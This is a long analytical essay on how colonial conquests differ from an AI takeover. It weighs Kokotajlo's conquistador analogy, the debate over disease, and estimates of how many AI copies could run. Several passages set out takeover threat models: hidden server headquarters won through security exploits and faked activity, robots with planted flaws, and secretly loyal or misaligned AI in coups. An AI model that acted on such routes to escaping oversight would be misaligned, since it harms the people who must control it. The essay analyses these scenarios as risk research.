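# How colonial conquests differ from an AI takeover

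## The conquest analogy and how to test it

The conquest analogy compares colonial conquests to an AI takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain control over human society that humans did not grant and cannot take back. Between 1506 and 1533, small Spanish and Portuguese forces overthrew the Aztec empire in Mexico and the Inca empire in Peru and captured trading ports around the Indian Ocean, at the expense of states with far more people and wealth. Some writers on AI risk conclude that a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend) could also start with very little and end up in control. Those who resist this conclusion usually point to disanalogies, which are differences between the two cases that change what we can infer about AI from the history.

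Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) set out the argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, written for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. He offered the conquistadors as men who had nothing godlike about them and won anyway. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a five-minute talk he gave that June, he described the view he was arguing against. It holds that an AI starts out in a laboratory with little money and no army, so to take over it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined, and only godlike intelligence or technology could make it that strong. Someone who believes this has little reason to fear human-level AI (about as capable as skilled people) and can save the worry for superintelligence (far more capable than any person or organisation).

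### Kokotajlo's argument

In premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Within a single generation, three small forces from Spain and Portugal took control of large regions.
2. They managed it despite four handicaps. They had a minuscule share of the world's resources and power, their technology and cunning were better than their enemies' but not much better, they knew very little about the places they attacked, and they fought among themselves.
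3. Luck does not explain the run of successes.
4. So a small force with a modest edge can occasionally conquer a large part of the world.
5. An AI could have an edge over people about as large as the one these men had over their enemies.
6. So takeover by an AI with few resources, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people sometimes think.

Kokotajlo supports the third premise by pointing out that the three conquerors came from one small corner of Europe at one time, which would be unlikely if luck or genius explained their success. He also reports something close to a prediction. When he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro, he guessed that there were similar stories from the same years, went looking, and found Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of. This supports his argument a little, but it doesn't answer the objection that people remember only the conquests that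 worked.

The fifth premise is the only one about AI, and it has the least support. Kokotajlo credits the European victories to technology together with strategic and diplomatic cunning. He thinks the cunning came from practice, because the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. No AI has practised conquest, but Kokotajlo suggests, without further argument, that an advantage in intelligence would perhaps substitute for an advantage in experience. He acknowledges that a set of historical cases proves nothing about AI, even if it is suggestive.

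### The three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in the spring of 1519. Kokotajlo says he had about 500 men and 13 horses. The American Historical Association's *What the Textbooks Have to Say* gives about 450 men, while a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO lists 600 men, 16 horses and 11 ships. The argument does not depend on which figure is correct. The number who went inland is also uncertain. Wilson (2024), in *Moctezuma's Revenge*, gives about 600 soldiers, but a 2007 article from the magazine *Military History*, republished by HistoryNet, gives only 300 Spaniards and 17 horses, with 50 warriors from the Totonac people of the coast and 200 porters.

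Kokotajlo makes one chronological mistake that matters. He has Cortés ally with Tlaxcala after the Mexica, who ruled the Aztec empire, drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520. He also describes Tlaxcala as a city that "was thinking about rebelling", but it was not under Aztec rule. It had resisted incorporation into the empire for decades, as the archaeologist David Carballo explains in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021). The Spaniards entered its territory in early September 1519, and the two sides made an alliance after several days of fighting. The American Historical Association's *Divisions and Conflicts between the Tlaxacalans and the Mexicas* describes Tlaxcalans urging Cortés to attack the city of Cholula and marching there with him before he had seen the capital. Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala's role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions*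 suggests a possible source of the confusion. When the defeated Spaniards returned to Tlaxcala in the summer of 1520, Cortés did not know how his allies would receive him. The alliance was in doubt then, but it was already most of a year old, so Cortés had local allies as well as his few hundred Europeans when he first entered Tenochtitlan.

Cortés entered Tenochtitlán on 8 November 1519, according to the American Historical Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas*. In the traditional account, which Kokotajlo follows, he then took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. *Surrender, coexistence and death in Tenochtitlán* disputes this, arguing that the Castilian and indigenous accounts describe a pact rather than an ordinary arrest. The governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had defied, then sent a force under Pánfilo de Narváez to bring him back (Kokotajlo says the governor came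 in person). Cortés marched to the coast, defeated the force and took the survivors into his own army. War broke out in the capital while he was away, and on 30 June 1520 he fled the city, losing two thirds of his men. Moctezuma died during the upheaval. Kokotajlo blames the Spaniards, while Mexico News Daily blames the city's residents.

The siege that ended the Aztec empire lasted from 26 May to 13 August 1521. According to Kokotajlo, the attackers included about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) also gives a thousand Spaniards at the end and states that they were less than 1% of the attackers, which implies an army of more than 100,000. Smallpox was killing people inside the city by then. How much disease contributed to the victory is disputed, and Wilson is among those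 who think Cortés posed no great threat before the epidemics.

Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, by Kokotajlo's count. The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one, but it was in the middle of a civil war and a plague. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother. Atahualpa let Pizarro approach because Pizarro promised peace, gifts and useful information. Pizarro ambushed the meeting, killed Atahualpa's retinue and took him prisoner. He issued orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some of the Inca generals. The Spaniards then ruled through puppets. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and led a revolt that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. Spanish dominance was not complete until 1572.

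In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal draw up a plan to capture strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and shut everyone else out of the trade. According to Kokotajlo, he had completed it by 1513. He usually commanded about a thousand European soldiers and had more support from home than Cortés and Pizarro did. Like them, he depended on allies from the societies under attack, who had their own reasons for fighting on his side. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, so Kokotajlo can cite him against the view that disease explains the American conquests. But he captured ports without conquering the empires behind them, so he is a better precedent for seizing the choke points of a trading system than for gaining control of a society.

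The numbers for Peru and the Indian Ocean are less reliable than those for Mexico. Kokotajlo summarised Wikipedia articles and wrote that he was not a historian. He later added that his original claims held up after he read three long history books.

### How the four handicaps hold up

Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. By the time of the siege, though, Kokotajlo's estimates put the two armies in the same range, with 80,000 to 300,000 warriors defending. The Spaniards had a minuscule share of power when they arrived, but the coalition that won did not. This doesn't refute the argument, since the Spaniards still had to gain that position somehow, but the interesting question becomes how 500 men came to lead 100,000, rather than how they beat an empire.

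The claim that the Spanish had only a modest edge in weapons holds up better. Kokotajlo says in his talk that an arquebus, a heavy matchlock gun, took two minutes to reload; the *Military History* article on HistoryNet says one and a half. Both note that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for the quilted cotton their opponents wore. The article adds that obsidian blades were sharper than steel, though more fragile, and estimates from the number of porters that Cortés carried ammunition for only seven to twelve hours of hard fighting. Kokotajlo argues that equipment alone did not decide the outcome. He doubts that 500 local warriors, given all of Cortés's gear, trained to use it expertly and then left on their own, would have taken over Mexico, so he looks to cunning to explain the rest of Cortés's success.

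The article disagrees with Kokotajlo about cunning. It rejects superior leadership and tactics as explanations and instead credits the Tlaxcalans, who had watched Spanish guns and crossbows break up their own formations. Mexican armies won by breaking the enemy's line and turning its flanks, which was very hard when both sides had the same weapons. Two hundred and fifty Spaniards could break the line, and thousands of Tlaxcalans could pour through the gap. If that is right, a small technical advantage became decisive because the Tlaxcalans had the army to exploit it. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that an AI takeover might need no new physical technology, only better software for piloting drones, cyberwarfare, military intelligence and persuasion. But it also means that such an advantage is of little use until a large human faction wants to use it.

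Ignorance harmed Cortés more than Kokotajlo acknowledges. He set out on rumours of a rich empire and learned as he went, but his early successes misled him. They had come against a Maya army of mostly conscripted commoners, and against Aztecs whose king had ordered them not to fight. Tlaxcala's trained soldiers then killed 50 of his 300 men, wounded most of the others and left him short of food, with a mutiny brewing. He survived because the Tlaxcalans called off the attack. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that breaks out of its training environment knowing only a few general facts about its makers, and argues that it could still be dangerous if it learned quickly. A present-day language model, trained on a large part of what people have written, would start much better informed than Cortés.

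Kokotajlo is right that the conquerors were disunited. Cortés fought Narváez, Pizarro's conquistadors fought a civil war in the middle of their conquest, and Albuquerque captured Malacca against the orders of a rival commander. From this he infers that AIs could take over the world while competing fiercely with one another. The inference would be stronger if he could explain why the locals failed to play the Spaniards off against each other, as the Spaniards did to them. He raises this question himself and answers that the reason was partly cunning but mostly other things.

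### Conquest as a chain of small victories

The June talk gives a better account of how 500 men came to lead 100,000. In it, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey, partly by beating rivals in battle and partly by offering a better Schelling point than they do (an option people choose because each expects the others to choose it too). The conqueror need not defeat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next fight. A rival may become an ally after losing, or without fighting at all.

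A conqueror whose following grows with each victory never has to be stronger than everyone else combined, only strong enough to win the next encounter. Suppose a force of strength *s* multiplies its following by *r* with every victory. After *n* victories its strength is *s* × *r*ⁿ. If each victory doubles the following, a force of 500 grows to more than 100,000 in eight victories. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk compared the process to an epidemic. Once the conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, the extent of the conquest depends less on the size of the advantage than on how many people there are to conquer. In the notation above, the threshold is *r* = 1, where a victory adds as much strength as the force loses in winning it.

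Mexico broadly fits this model, with two awkward exceptions. One is Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, which joined him when he was close to destruction. According to HistoryNet, the Tlaxcalans were winning the battle but stopped because the Aztecs had encircled them, picked off their allies, and would probably defeat them within twenty years whether or not they crushed the Spaniards. Internal rivalry also contributed, since one of the confederacy's rulers stood to gain if the other's war failed. The American Historical Association's account supports Kokotajlo more, because in it heavy losses to Spanish weapons tipped the debate towards peace. In both accounts, the decision depended on local politics that Cortés did not control and barely understood.

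The other exception is that followers leave. At the end of June 1521, in the middle of the siege, the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards in one battle, captured 68 others and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of the attackers went home, according to Oxford University Press, and returned in July when the defenders were in retreat. So *r* can suddenly fall below 1. A conqueror who depends on accumulating followers is more vulnerable to a single visible defeat than one who starts with overwhelming strength, and the same would be true of an AI whose power consisted mostly of people who expected it to win.

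### Analogy, counterexample and the test

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the form of an argument by analogy: B leads to C; A resembles B; therefore A leads to C. "Resembles" here means that A and B are sufficiently similar in the relevant ways, so the argument depends on which ways are relevant. The post refers readers to Matthew Barnett, who had earlier pressed Kokotajlo on the role of disease, for an account of how such arguments go wrong.

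Barnett argued more generally in 2024 that people in the AI risk debate keep mistaking illustrations for arguments, and that they choose illustrations for the picture they evoke. For example, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that may grow up to tear your face off. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He accepts the chimpanzee as an illustration that a well-raised AI might conceivably turn on its makers, but says it gives no reason to think this is likely. He thinks evidence of likelihood requires a base rate, drawn from a deliberate search for every relevant case, including those that don't support the conclusion. Three famous conquests are too selective a sample to provide one.

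Kokotajlo answers this well in his talk, where he calls the conquistadors counterexamples. He was attacking the universal claim that nobody takes over a society without first having more power than all of it combined. A single case refutes a universal claim, and the case need not resemble an AI in any other respect. This use of the history fits the purpose Barnett accepts, which is to show that something is possible.

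However, a counterexample shows only that the rule has exceptions and leaves open whether an AI would be one of them. Someone who finds takeover implausible can accept the history and still object that the conquistadors succeeded because they had something an AI will lack. Kokotajlo's conclusion is also about plausibility, which a counterexample alone can't establish. He needs his fifth premise for that, and the disanalogies matter again in assessing that premise.

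Most differences between Hernán Cortés and an AI don't affect the analogy. A difference weakens it only if, first, the outcome of the conquest depended on the factor that differs and, second, the AI has no substitute for that factor. Horses arguably meet the first condition, since cavalry gave the Spaniards a speed that nobody in Mexico could match. They fail the second, because an AI with access to vehicles or drones would not need them. Judging the first condition means asking what would have happened without the factor, as Kokotajlo does with his 500 local warriors. The answers are never certain, but they are better when they rest on what historians know about a particular month of a campaign.

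The month matters because a conquest has phases, and a factor may be indispensable in one and play no part in another. The phases are entry (gaining a foothold), seizure (taking the centre of power) and holding (keeping that power against revolt). Kokotajlo writes that Cortés ruled Mexico two years after invading it, which treats seizure and holding as one phase. According to Oxford University Press, the thousand Spaniards present in August 1521 were very far from controlling the country, and two native city-states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were the powers best placed to dominate the region. Campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years. According to the American Historical Association, the Spaniards took the rest of the century to conquer what became New Spain.

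Cortés gained soldiers as new Spaniards arrived by sea, whereas an AI might have no such reinforcements. On the Mexican evidence, this difference would hardly have affected the first seizure of the capital. Cortés reached Tenochtitlan in November 1519, and gained whatever hold he had over Moctezuma, with a few hundred Spaniards and the allies he had collected on the way. The first large group of new Spaniards, led by Narváez, did not land until 1520. When the city rose against Cortés, he lost it even with Narváez's men added to his own. HistoryNet estimates that landings over the course of the war multiplied the number of Spaniards perhaps eightfold, and that about half of them survived. A lack of reinforcements would therefore be a serious problem for an AI trying to hold what it had seized, unless it could make up the numbers with machines under its control or with human followers. Cortés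 and his successors also relied heavily on followers. In the campaigns after 1521, Nahuas and other Mesoamericans fighting on the Spanish side continued to outnumber the conquistadors.

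## Support from a home state

Spain and Portugal could supply a conqueror with men, ships, weapons and credit. They could also give him legal title to what he took, a safe place to retreat to, and a believable threat that more soldiers would follow. A misaligned AI has no home state to support it. If the conquests depended on this support, the analogy works only for an AI that can get the same things elsewhere.

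Kokotajlo thinks the conquests did not depend on support from a home state. He writes that all three were "more or less completed without support from home" and calls them examples of non-state entities conquering states. He concedes that Spain and Portugal sent reinforcements, but points out that neither came close to fighting with its full strength. That is true, but the conquests could still have depended on those reinforcements, because a few hundred men can be indispensable at the right moment even if the country could have sent a hundred times as many.

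### Men, ships and money

Cortés sailed from Cuba, a Spanish colony, rather than from Spain. Mexica Podcast's *Cortes Expedition Personnel* collects the early counts of his force. Bernal Díaz, who served in it, listed 508 men, about 100 sailors, 11 ships, 16 horses, 14 cannon, 32 crossbowmen and 13 musketeers. Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's biographer, gave 550 Spaniards, 50 sailors and 200 indigenous Cuban porters.

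This and one ship under Francisco de Saucedo, which reached Vera Cruz in July 1519, were nearly all that Cortés got from anyone who meant to help him. Once in Mexico, he defied Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, whom HistoryNet describes as his patron. The biggest group of newcomers was the force Velázquez sent to arrest him in 1520. According to Brokmann's *La expedición de Pánfilo de Narváez y la Batalla de Cempoala* (2020), it was three times the size of the Spanish group then in Tenochtitlan. Cortés won many of these men over with money. Noticonquista's *La derrota de Narváez* (2020) describes him sending gifts and promises into their camp before the battle, in the belief that "dineros quebrantan peñas" (money breaks rocks).

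Cortés soon needed more men. Macmillan's *The Conquest of Mexico*, a textbook extract, puts the number of Spaniards who escaped with him from Tenochtitlan on 30 June 1520 at only about 100. Most estimates are several times higher. But even if 400 escaped, they made up less than half of the roughly 1,000 Spaniards who besieged the city the following year. The others must have come from the coast or from ships that landed in the meantime.

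The Spanish crown paid for little of this. Even the 13 boats Cortés used in the siege seem to have been a private expense. Martín López, the shipwright who built them, apparently paid the workmen himself and then spent decades claiming compensation. So Cortés depended much more on a nearby supply of armed Spaniards who wanted gold than on any decision by the Spanish state.

Pizarro captured Atahualpa in November 1532 with 168 men, including some of the roughly 100 who had joined him on the way with Hernando de Soto. Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, brought about 150 more in April 1533, in time for the march on Cuzco. Manco Inca's later revolt is harder to interpret. His army destroyed four columns of reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco, which suggests that the garrison could survive without them. But the columns also diverted Manco's army while his followers were losing heart, and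 a force with no home state would not have had that help.

Albuquerque, by contrast, carried out a royal plan as the king's officer, and Portugal sent a fleet to India every year, so he is a poor example of a non-state entity.

Albuquerque usually commanded about a thousand Europeans, roughly as many as Cortés had at the siege of Tenochtitlan. Cortés brought down an empire as a rebel, while Albuquerque took a string of ports with his king's support. This doesn't show that support was unimportant, because Albuquerque wanted only ports and had no epidemic or civil war to help him. He also had to hold distant places at the same time, which is hard to imagine without regular ships. But relying on the king left him vulnerable to rivals at the Portuguese court, who eventually got him demoted, whereas Velázquez could remove Cortés only by defeating him.

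Support from home therefore mattered least when the attacker had surprise. Cortés gained his hold over Moctezuma, and Pizarro captured Atahualpa, with no more than a few hundred Spaniards each. Both had received reinforcements by then, but from Spanish colonies in the Americas rather than from Spain. By 1521 Cortés had lost the advantage of surprise and had to take Tenochtitlan by siege. Native warriors made up about 99% of his army, so the army might conceivably have won with only the Spaniards who had survived the previous summer, but nobody can say. Kokotajlo's claim is fair for the capture of the two emperors, doubtful for the siege, and wrong for Albuquerque's ports.

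### Title, refuge and the threat of more

Legal title protected a conqueror from other Spaniards, who might otherwise arrest him or take his winnings, but it did nothing to defeat the Mexica. Pizarro obtained a royal agreement in 1529, before he set out. Cortés had no such authority to conquer Mexico, so he founded the town of Vera Cruz and appointed a council, which then authorised his march inland. Narváez, who led the force from Cuba, sent messengers to announce that he was the legitimate authority. Charles V, the king of Spain, did not make Cortés governor until October 1522, more than a year after Tenochtitlan fell.

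Cortés also had no safe retreat to Spanish territory. He had scuttled his ships to prevent desertion, and Velázquez wanted him arrested. When he fled Tenochtitlan, he went about a hundred miles to Tlaxcala, where his allies let him regroup.

The threat that more Spaniards would follow was useful even when Cortés had no right to make it. Kokotajlo suggests that Cortés and Pizarro may have needed to claim they represented a large state to get audiences with the emperors. In the discussion of his article, he went further and argued that all three conquerors benefited from seeming to speak for a power that would soon send more men, although in Cortés's case the men were coming to arrest him.

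Brokmann writes that when a second Spanish force landed, Moctezuma heard about it before Cortés did. Moctezuma's attitude changed, and Cortés's native allies began to have doubts. The bluff had worked partly because nobody in Mexico could ask Charles V whether Cortés spoke for him, and now there were other Spaniards to ask. Cortés recovered by attacking quickly. In the long run the threat proved accurate, since Spanish ships kept arriving.

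Kokotajlo proposes an equivalent for an AI, which could tell people that every future AI would give the same advice, so they must either get along with this one or do without AI altogether. But its makers could test this claim by asking another model, whereas Moctezuma could not ask another king. An AI might do better to claim that copies of it were already running elsewhere, which its makers would find hard to disprove and have some reason to believe.

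### Copies in place of reinforcements

An AI could reinforce itself by running more copies. Training a large model takes far more computation than running it, so a company with enough machines to train one can afterwards run a great many. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, estimated how many, using figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The calculation is short:

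- 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.
- A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is about 317 million years.
- The computation used in training could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year each.

Karnofsky noted that this many AI copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. One reader objected that a developer might spend 99% of its budget on training and have nothing left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably provide at least that much again once it had worked.

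His estimate is now old, and it depended on guesses about the 2030s. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and co-authors, gives a range of 1 million to 10 billion copies by 2030, if AI is then as efficient as the human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computation run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Both ends imply the same hardware, about 10²³ FLOP per second in total. Karnofsky's figure, spread over a year, implies about 3 × 10²². The two estimates of total hardware differ by only a factor of about three, and most of the uncertainty is about how much work each machine could do.

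Forethought adds that copies would work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many as an American worker. A developer could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. At ten times human speed, a copy working around the clock would do about a month's thinking in a day.

For hardware that already exists, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, used a different method. They estimated that OpenAI's models generated about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. However, OpenAI's GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Their combined estimate was 7 million workers,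 with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, for only the tasks that AI could already do. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a brain, taken as 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, gives only about 100,000 workers.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power in 2026 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Denain and colleagues based their estimate of AI workers partly on 480,000 H100s running OpenAI's models. If every AI chip in the world produced as much as those did, together they would do the work of about 290 million workers. This is very close to Karnofsky's number, but his was for a single developer. OpenAI used only a little over a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so an AI confined to one company would start with a minority of it.

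Copies of an AI have clear advantages over Spaniards as reinforcements. They don't have to cross an ocean, and they start with everything the original has learned. Copies of a single model also start with the same goals, whereas Narváez's men had orders to arrest Cortés, who had to buy their loyalty. Cooperation between different models is less certain. When a reader asked why AIs with even slightly different goals would work together, Karnofsky thought it reasonably likely if their makers had trained them in very similar ways, but he did not claim to know.

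Copies need machines to run on, and someone owns those machines. All these estimates count the copies a company could run for its own purposes. A misaligned AI could use that capacity only until the company noticed. Otherwise, it would have to find machines elsewhere.

An AI might pay for the machines it runs on by selling its work. Denain and colleagues calculated that GPT-5 could do an hour's software work for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. An AI that charged half the human price would earn at least two and a half times its computing costs, and could rent more machines with the profit. That income would be a good substitute for credit from a home state. But someone would still have to sign the contracts and own the bank account, and the AI could not solve that problem by copying itself.

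### The human patron

Karnofsky answered that an AI could recruit people to rent servers and buy property in their own names. The AI's base would then officially belong to humans, and the authorities would struggle to recognise it as a threat. A head of state or the chief executive of an AI company could help the AI far more.

*AI-Enabled Coups* is about people of that kind. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI that surpasses the best human experts could replace them. A leader could insist that the AI obey him personally, or secretly have it built to be loyal to him. He could also keep the strongest systems to himself and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into military computers.

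The secret route is the most elaborate. A chief executive first replaces his researchers with AI that follows his orders. He tells it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to the next. Eventually the army buys robots and drones that run his company's software, and they carry out the coup on his order. He might not need many of them. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

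A patron like this would give an AI most of what a home state gave a conqueror. He could provide computing power, money and legal authority, and stop other people from shutting the AI down. He would also belong to the society under attack, so the AI would start in a better position than Cortés, whose king, Charles V, was across the Atlantic and had no authority that the Mexica recognised.

However, a coup of this kind differs from an AI takeover because a loyal AI hands power to the person who gave the orders. That could be a terrible outcome, but a human would still rule. In an AI takeover, the AI keeps power for its own ends, and no human can take it back.

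A coup could still turn into a takeover. According to Forethought, if the leader's AI were secretly misaligned, the coup might well succeed until the AI seized power for itself. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post that announced the report, argued that the leader would struggle to prevent this. Most people would oppose what he was doing, so he couldn't easily use them to supervise the AI and would have to trust it.

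The same commenter thought that if the AI did hand over power, this would be good evidence that it was aligned. Another reader doubted this, because a human leader who was useful to a misaligned AI during the coup might still be useful to it afterwards. The Spaniards did something similar in Peru, where they kept Manco Inca on the throne while they put down revolts. Kokotajlo imagines an AI version in which a human faction wins a war with the help of AI advisers. By the end the advisers are the real rulers, and they use the people who obey them against those who don't.

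An AI would get this help only if it seemed obedient. Forethought thinks people are less likely to attempt a coup with systems that are obviously misaligned. The AI would also have to stay useful until its patron could no longer switch it off. Cortés did much the same with Velázquez, accepting his backing in Cuba and then ignoring his orders once in Mexico.

### When the missing home state is a handicap

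Lacking a home state would seriously handicap a human-level AI that escaped onto a few machines with no powerful person behind it. It might still seize control by surprise, since Cortés and Pizarro each gained control of an emperor with no more than a few hundred Spaniards. But it would struggle afterwards, once the defenders had organised and it could not quickly replace its losses.

If a company were already running millions of copies of a human-level AI, the AI would have much less need of a home state, because it would already have large numbers. Like Albuquerque, it would be well supplied by an organisation that could also remove it. If it had a patron who controlled the company or the government, it would be in less danger of removal for as long as the patron trusted it.

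A superintelligence might find money, machines and patrons so quickly that lacking a home state's support would hardly matter. That depends on assumptions about its abilities, and the colonial conquests provide no evidence for them.

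## Human bodies and the diseases they carried

The reinforcements that reached Cortés were men, who could do things that copies of an AI cannot, such as walk to a capital or guard a prisoner. They also needed food and could die. In Mexico they brought smallpox, which some critics of the conquest analogy think did more than the Spaniards to bring down the Aztec empire.

### What a body gave a conqueror, and what it cost him

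Pizarro talked his way into a meeting with Atahualpa, but he needed armed men there to seize the emperor, kill several thousand of his followers and guard him for eight months. Cortés's influence over Moctezuma, whether it began with an arrest or a pact, also depended on having soldiers in the middle of the city. After Pizarro took Cuzco, his men stayed as a garrison and were still holding it when Manco Inca's revolt began.

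Colonial soldiers could also live on local food. The Spaniards in Mexico ate maize, which farmers grew all over the country. The chips and electricity that an AI needs are much easier to withhold.

Some conquerors also married into local ruling families or had children with their members. Tlaxcalan lords gave daughters to Cortés's captains. Pizarro had children with Quispe Sisa, a daughter of the emperor Huayna Capac, and by some accounts her mother sent warriors to help him when Manco's army attacked Lima in 1536. A ruling family with Spanish grandchildren had a reason to want the Spaniards to win. An AI can't form family ties like these, though it can offer people money or power.

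The conquerors' physical vulnerability mattered most in the early stages, when a conquest could depend on one man. In 1521, the defenders of Tenochtitlan captured 68 Spaniards in one day and briefly seized Cortés too, before his men cut him free. If he had died on the temple with the others, the coalition he led might well have broken up. When rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, Spain kept Peru because the conquest no longer depended on him.

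Deleting one copy of an AI would not end it, because another copy can carry on if the file that stores the model survives somewhere. Cortés was most exposed to being killed during entry and seizure, and an AI would be safest from that danger. But its copies share the same weaknesses. A trick that fools one will probably fool the rest, and the owner of a data centre can stop thousands of them at once, which nobody could do to an army.

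An AI has no body, so it needs people or machines to hold ground for it, for example by occupying a building or arresting a president.

### Karnofsky's answer

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous without bodies. He says they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He asks the reader to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation with only an internet connection. He argues that we should worry about them, and so we should worry about a similar population of AIs.

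He asks whether AIs could succeed at this, assuming that they want to and that they coordinate with one another. He sets aside why they would want to.

The most serious objection, which Karnofsky raises himself, is that people could unplug the servers. He agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AIs to find some way to protect itself. His illustration makes that look easier than it is, because people on another planet are out of reach, while the AIs' servers are in buildings on Earth that police officers can walk into. To stop the police, the AIs would need guards or weapons, and they would have to acquire them while defenseless, whereas Cortés could defend his camp from the day he landed.

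In an appendix, Karnofsky describes how AIs might get through this period. They would need a "headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and build military equipment. Human allies could acquire one for them, or the AIs could secretly use a company's own server farm by exploiting security flaws in its computers and faking evidence of ordinary work. They could also spread out over several sites. Eventually they would have enough destructive power that governments would hesitate to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack many fairly small countries.

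The plan depends on secrecy lasting until deterrence is in place. Karnofsky thinks it could, because people might see the AIs gathering resources and behaving unethically without grasping how far things had gone. That is possible, but he presents the whole appendix as speculation, and its hardest step was easy for the Spaniards because they had bodies.

Karnofsky expects companies and governments to put AI in charge of many cars, robots, drones and aircraft because it is useful there. An AI that already operated a country's military drones would have a substitute for soldiers, paid for by its owners, before any conflict began. He also suggests that AIs could help manufacture robots with hidden flaws that let the AIs take control later. He doesn't think a takeover requires any of this, but control of such machines would answer the objection far better than a secret headquarters does. How well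 depends on how many of the machines exist and whether they can work for long without people to repair them.

An AI would need no robots for small physical tasks, because it could hire people. Delivery and ride-hailing companies already use software to assign jobs to workers who never meet a manager, so instructions and payment from an unseen employer would not seem strange. A hired worker could rent a warehouse or install a server without knowing what it was for. Hiring people would help with entry but much less with seizure or holding, because a courier has no reason to stay when soldiers arrive, as a garrison must. The Spaniards in Mexico had little choice but to stay, since Cortés had scuttled their ships.

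### Barnett's objection

The argument about disease began in the comments on Kokotajlo's article. Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo had credited the conquistadors' technology and cunning with victories that were due to smallpox, measles, influenza and other Old World diseases. By some estimates, these diseases killed 90% to 95% of the native population of the Americas. Barnett read the historians as saying that disease was the main reason the Aztec and Inca empires fell. He added that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had weapons no better than those of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans had long lived with Old World diseases, so disease did not give Europeans the same advantage over them.

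If Barnett is right, a small force can still conquer a large society, but the colonial conquests don't show that a small edge in technology and strategy is enough to do it. He pointed out that even a technologically primitive tribe might take over the world if it were immune to something that was killing everyone else.

Kokotajlo had two main replies. The first was that Albuquerque won in the Indian Ocean without any help from disease. The second was that even an epidemic that killed most of the defenders would leave nearly all of the conquest unexplained. If 500 invaders face a society of 5 million, the defenders outnumber them 10,000 to 1. If an epidemic then kills 90% of the defenders and none of the invaders, the remaining half a million still outnumber the invaders 1,000 to 1. The disease would have to kill 99.99% of the defenders to make the two sides equal in number. Kokotajlo argued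 that a small force that can beat a society 1,000 times its size is almost as alarming as one that can beat a society 10,000 times its size.

Barnett answered that when many people die, a society's power falls by more than its population does. If 90% die, the chain of command collapses and what is left is hardly a civilisation. He could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if 90% of the Spanish had just died. He thought disease was especially likely to break up a society because it does its damage from within, while an outside enemy tends to unite people. The Aztecs and Incas also had no germ theory, and may have blamed the gods or each other.

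Another participant put this in numbers, and both men accepted the summary. In Kokotajlo's view, a society that loses 90% of its people loses about 90% of its power. In Barnett's view, it loses 99.9% or more. If the defenders begin with 10,000 times the invaders' power, Kokotajlo's assumption leaves them with 1,000 times as much. Barnett's leaves them with at most 10 times as much, so smallpox would account for most of the conquest.

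Kokotajlo then argued that Cortés and Pizarro won by getting people to ally with them or obey them, so the dispute depended on whether people would have done so without the disease. He predicted that history books would show that they would have, because he thought the allies were mostly moved by hatred of Tenochtitlan and by the apparent power of the newcomers.

### Smallpox in Mexico

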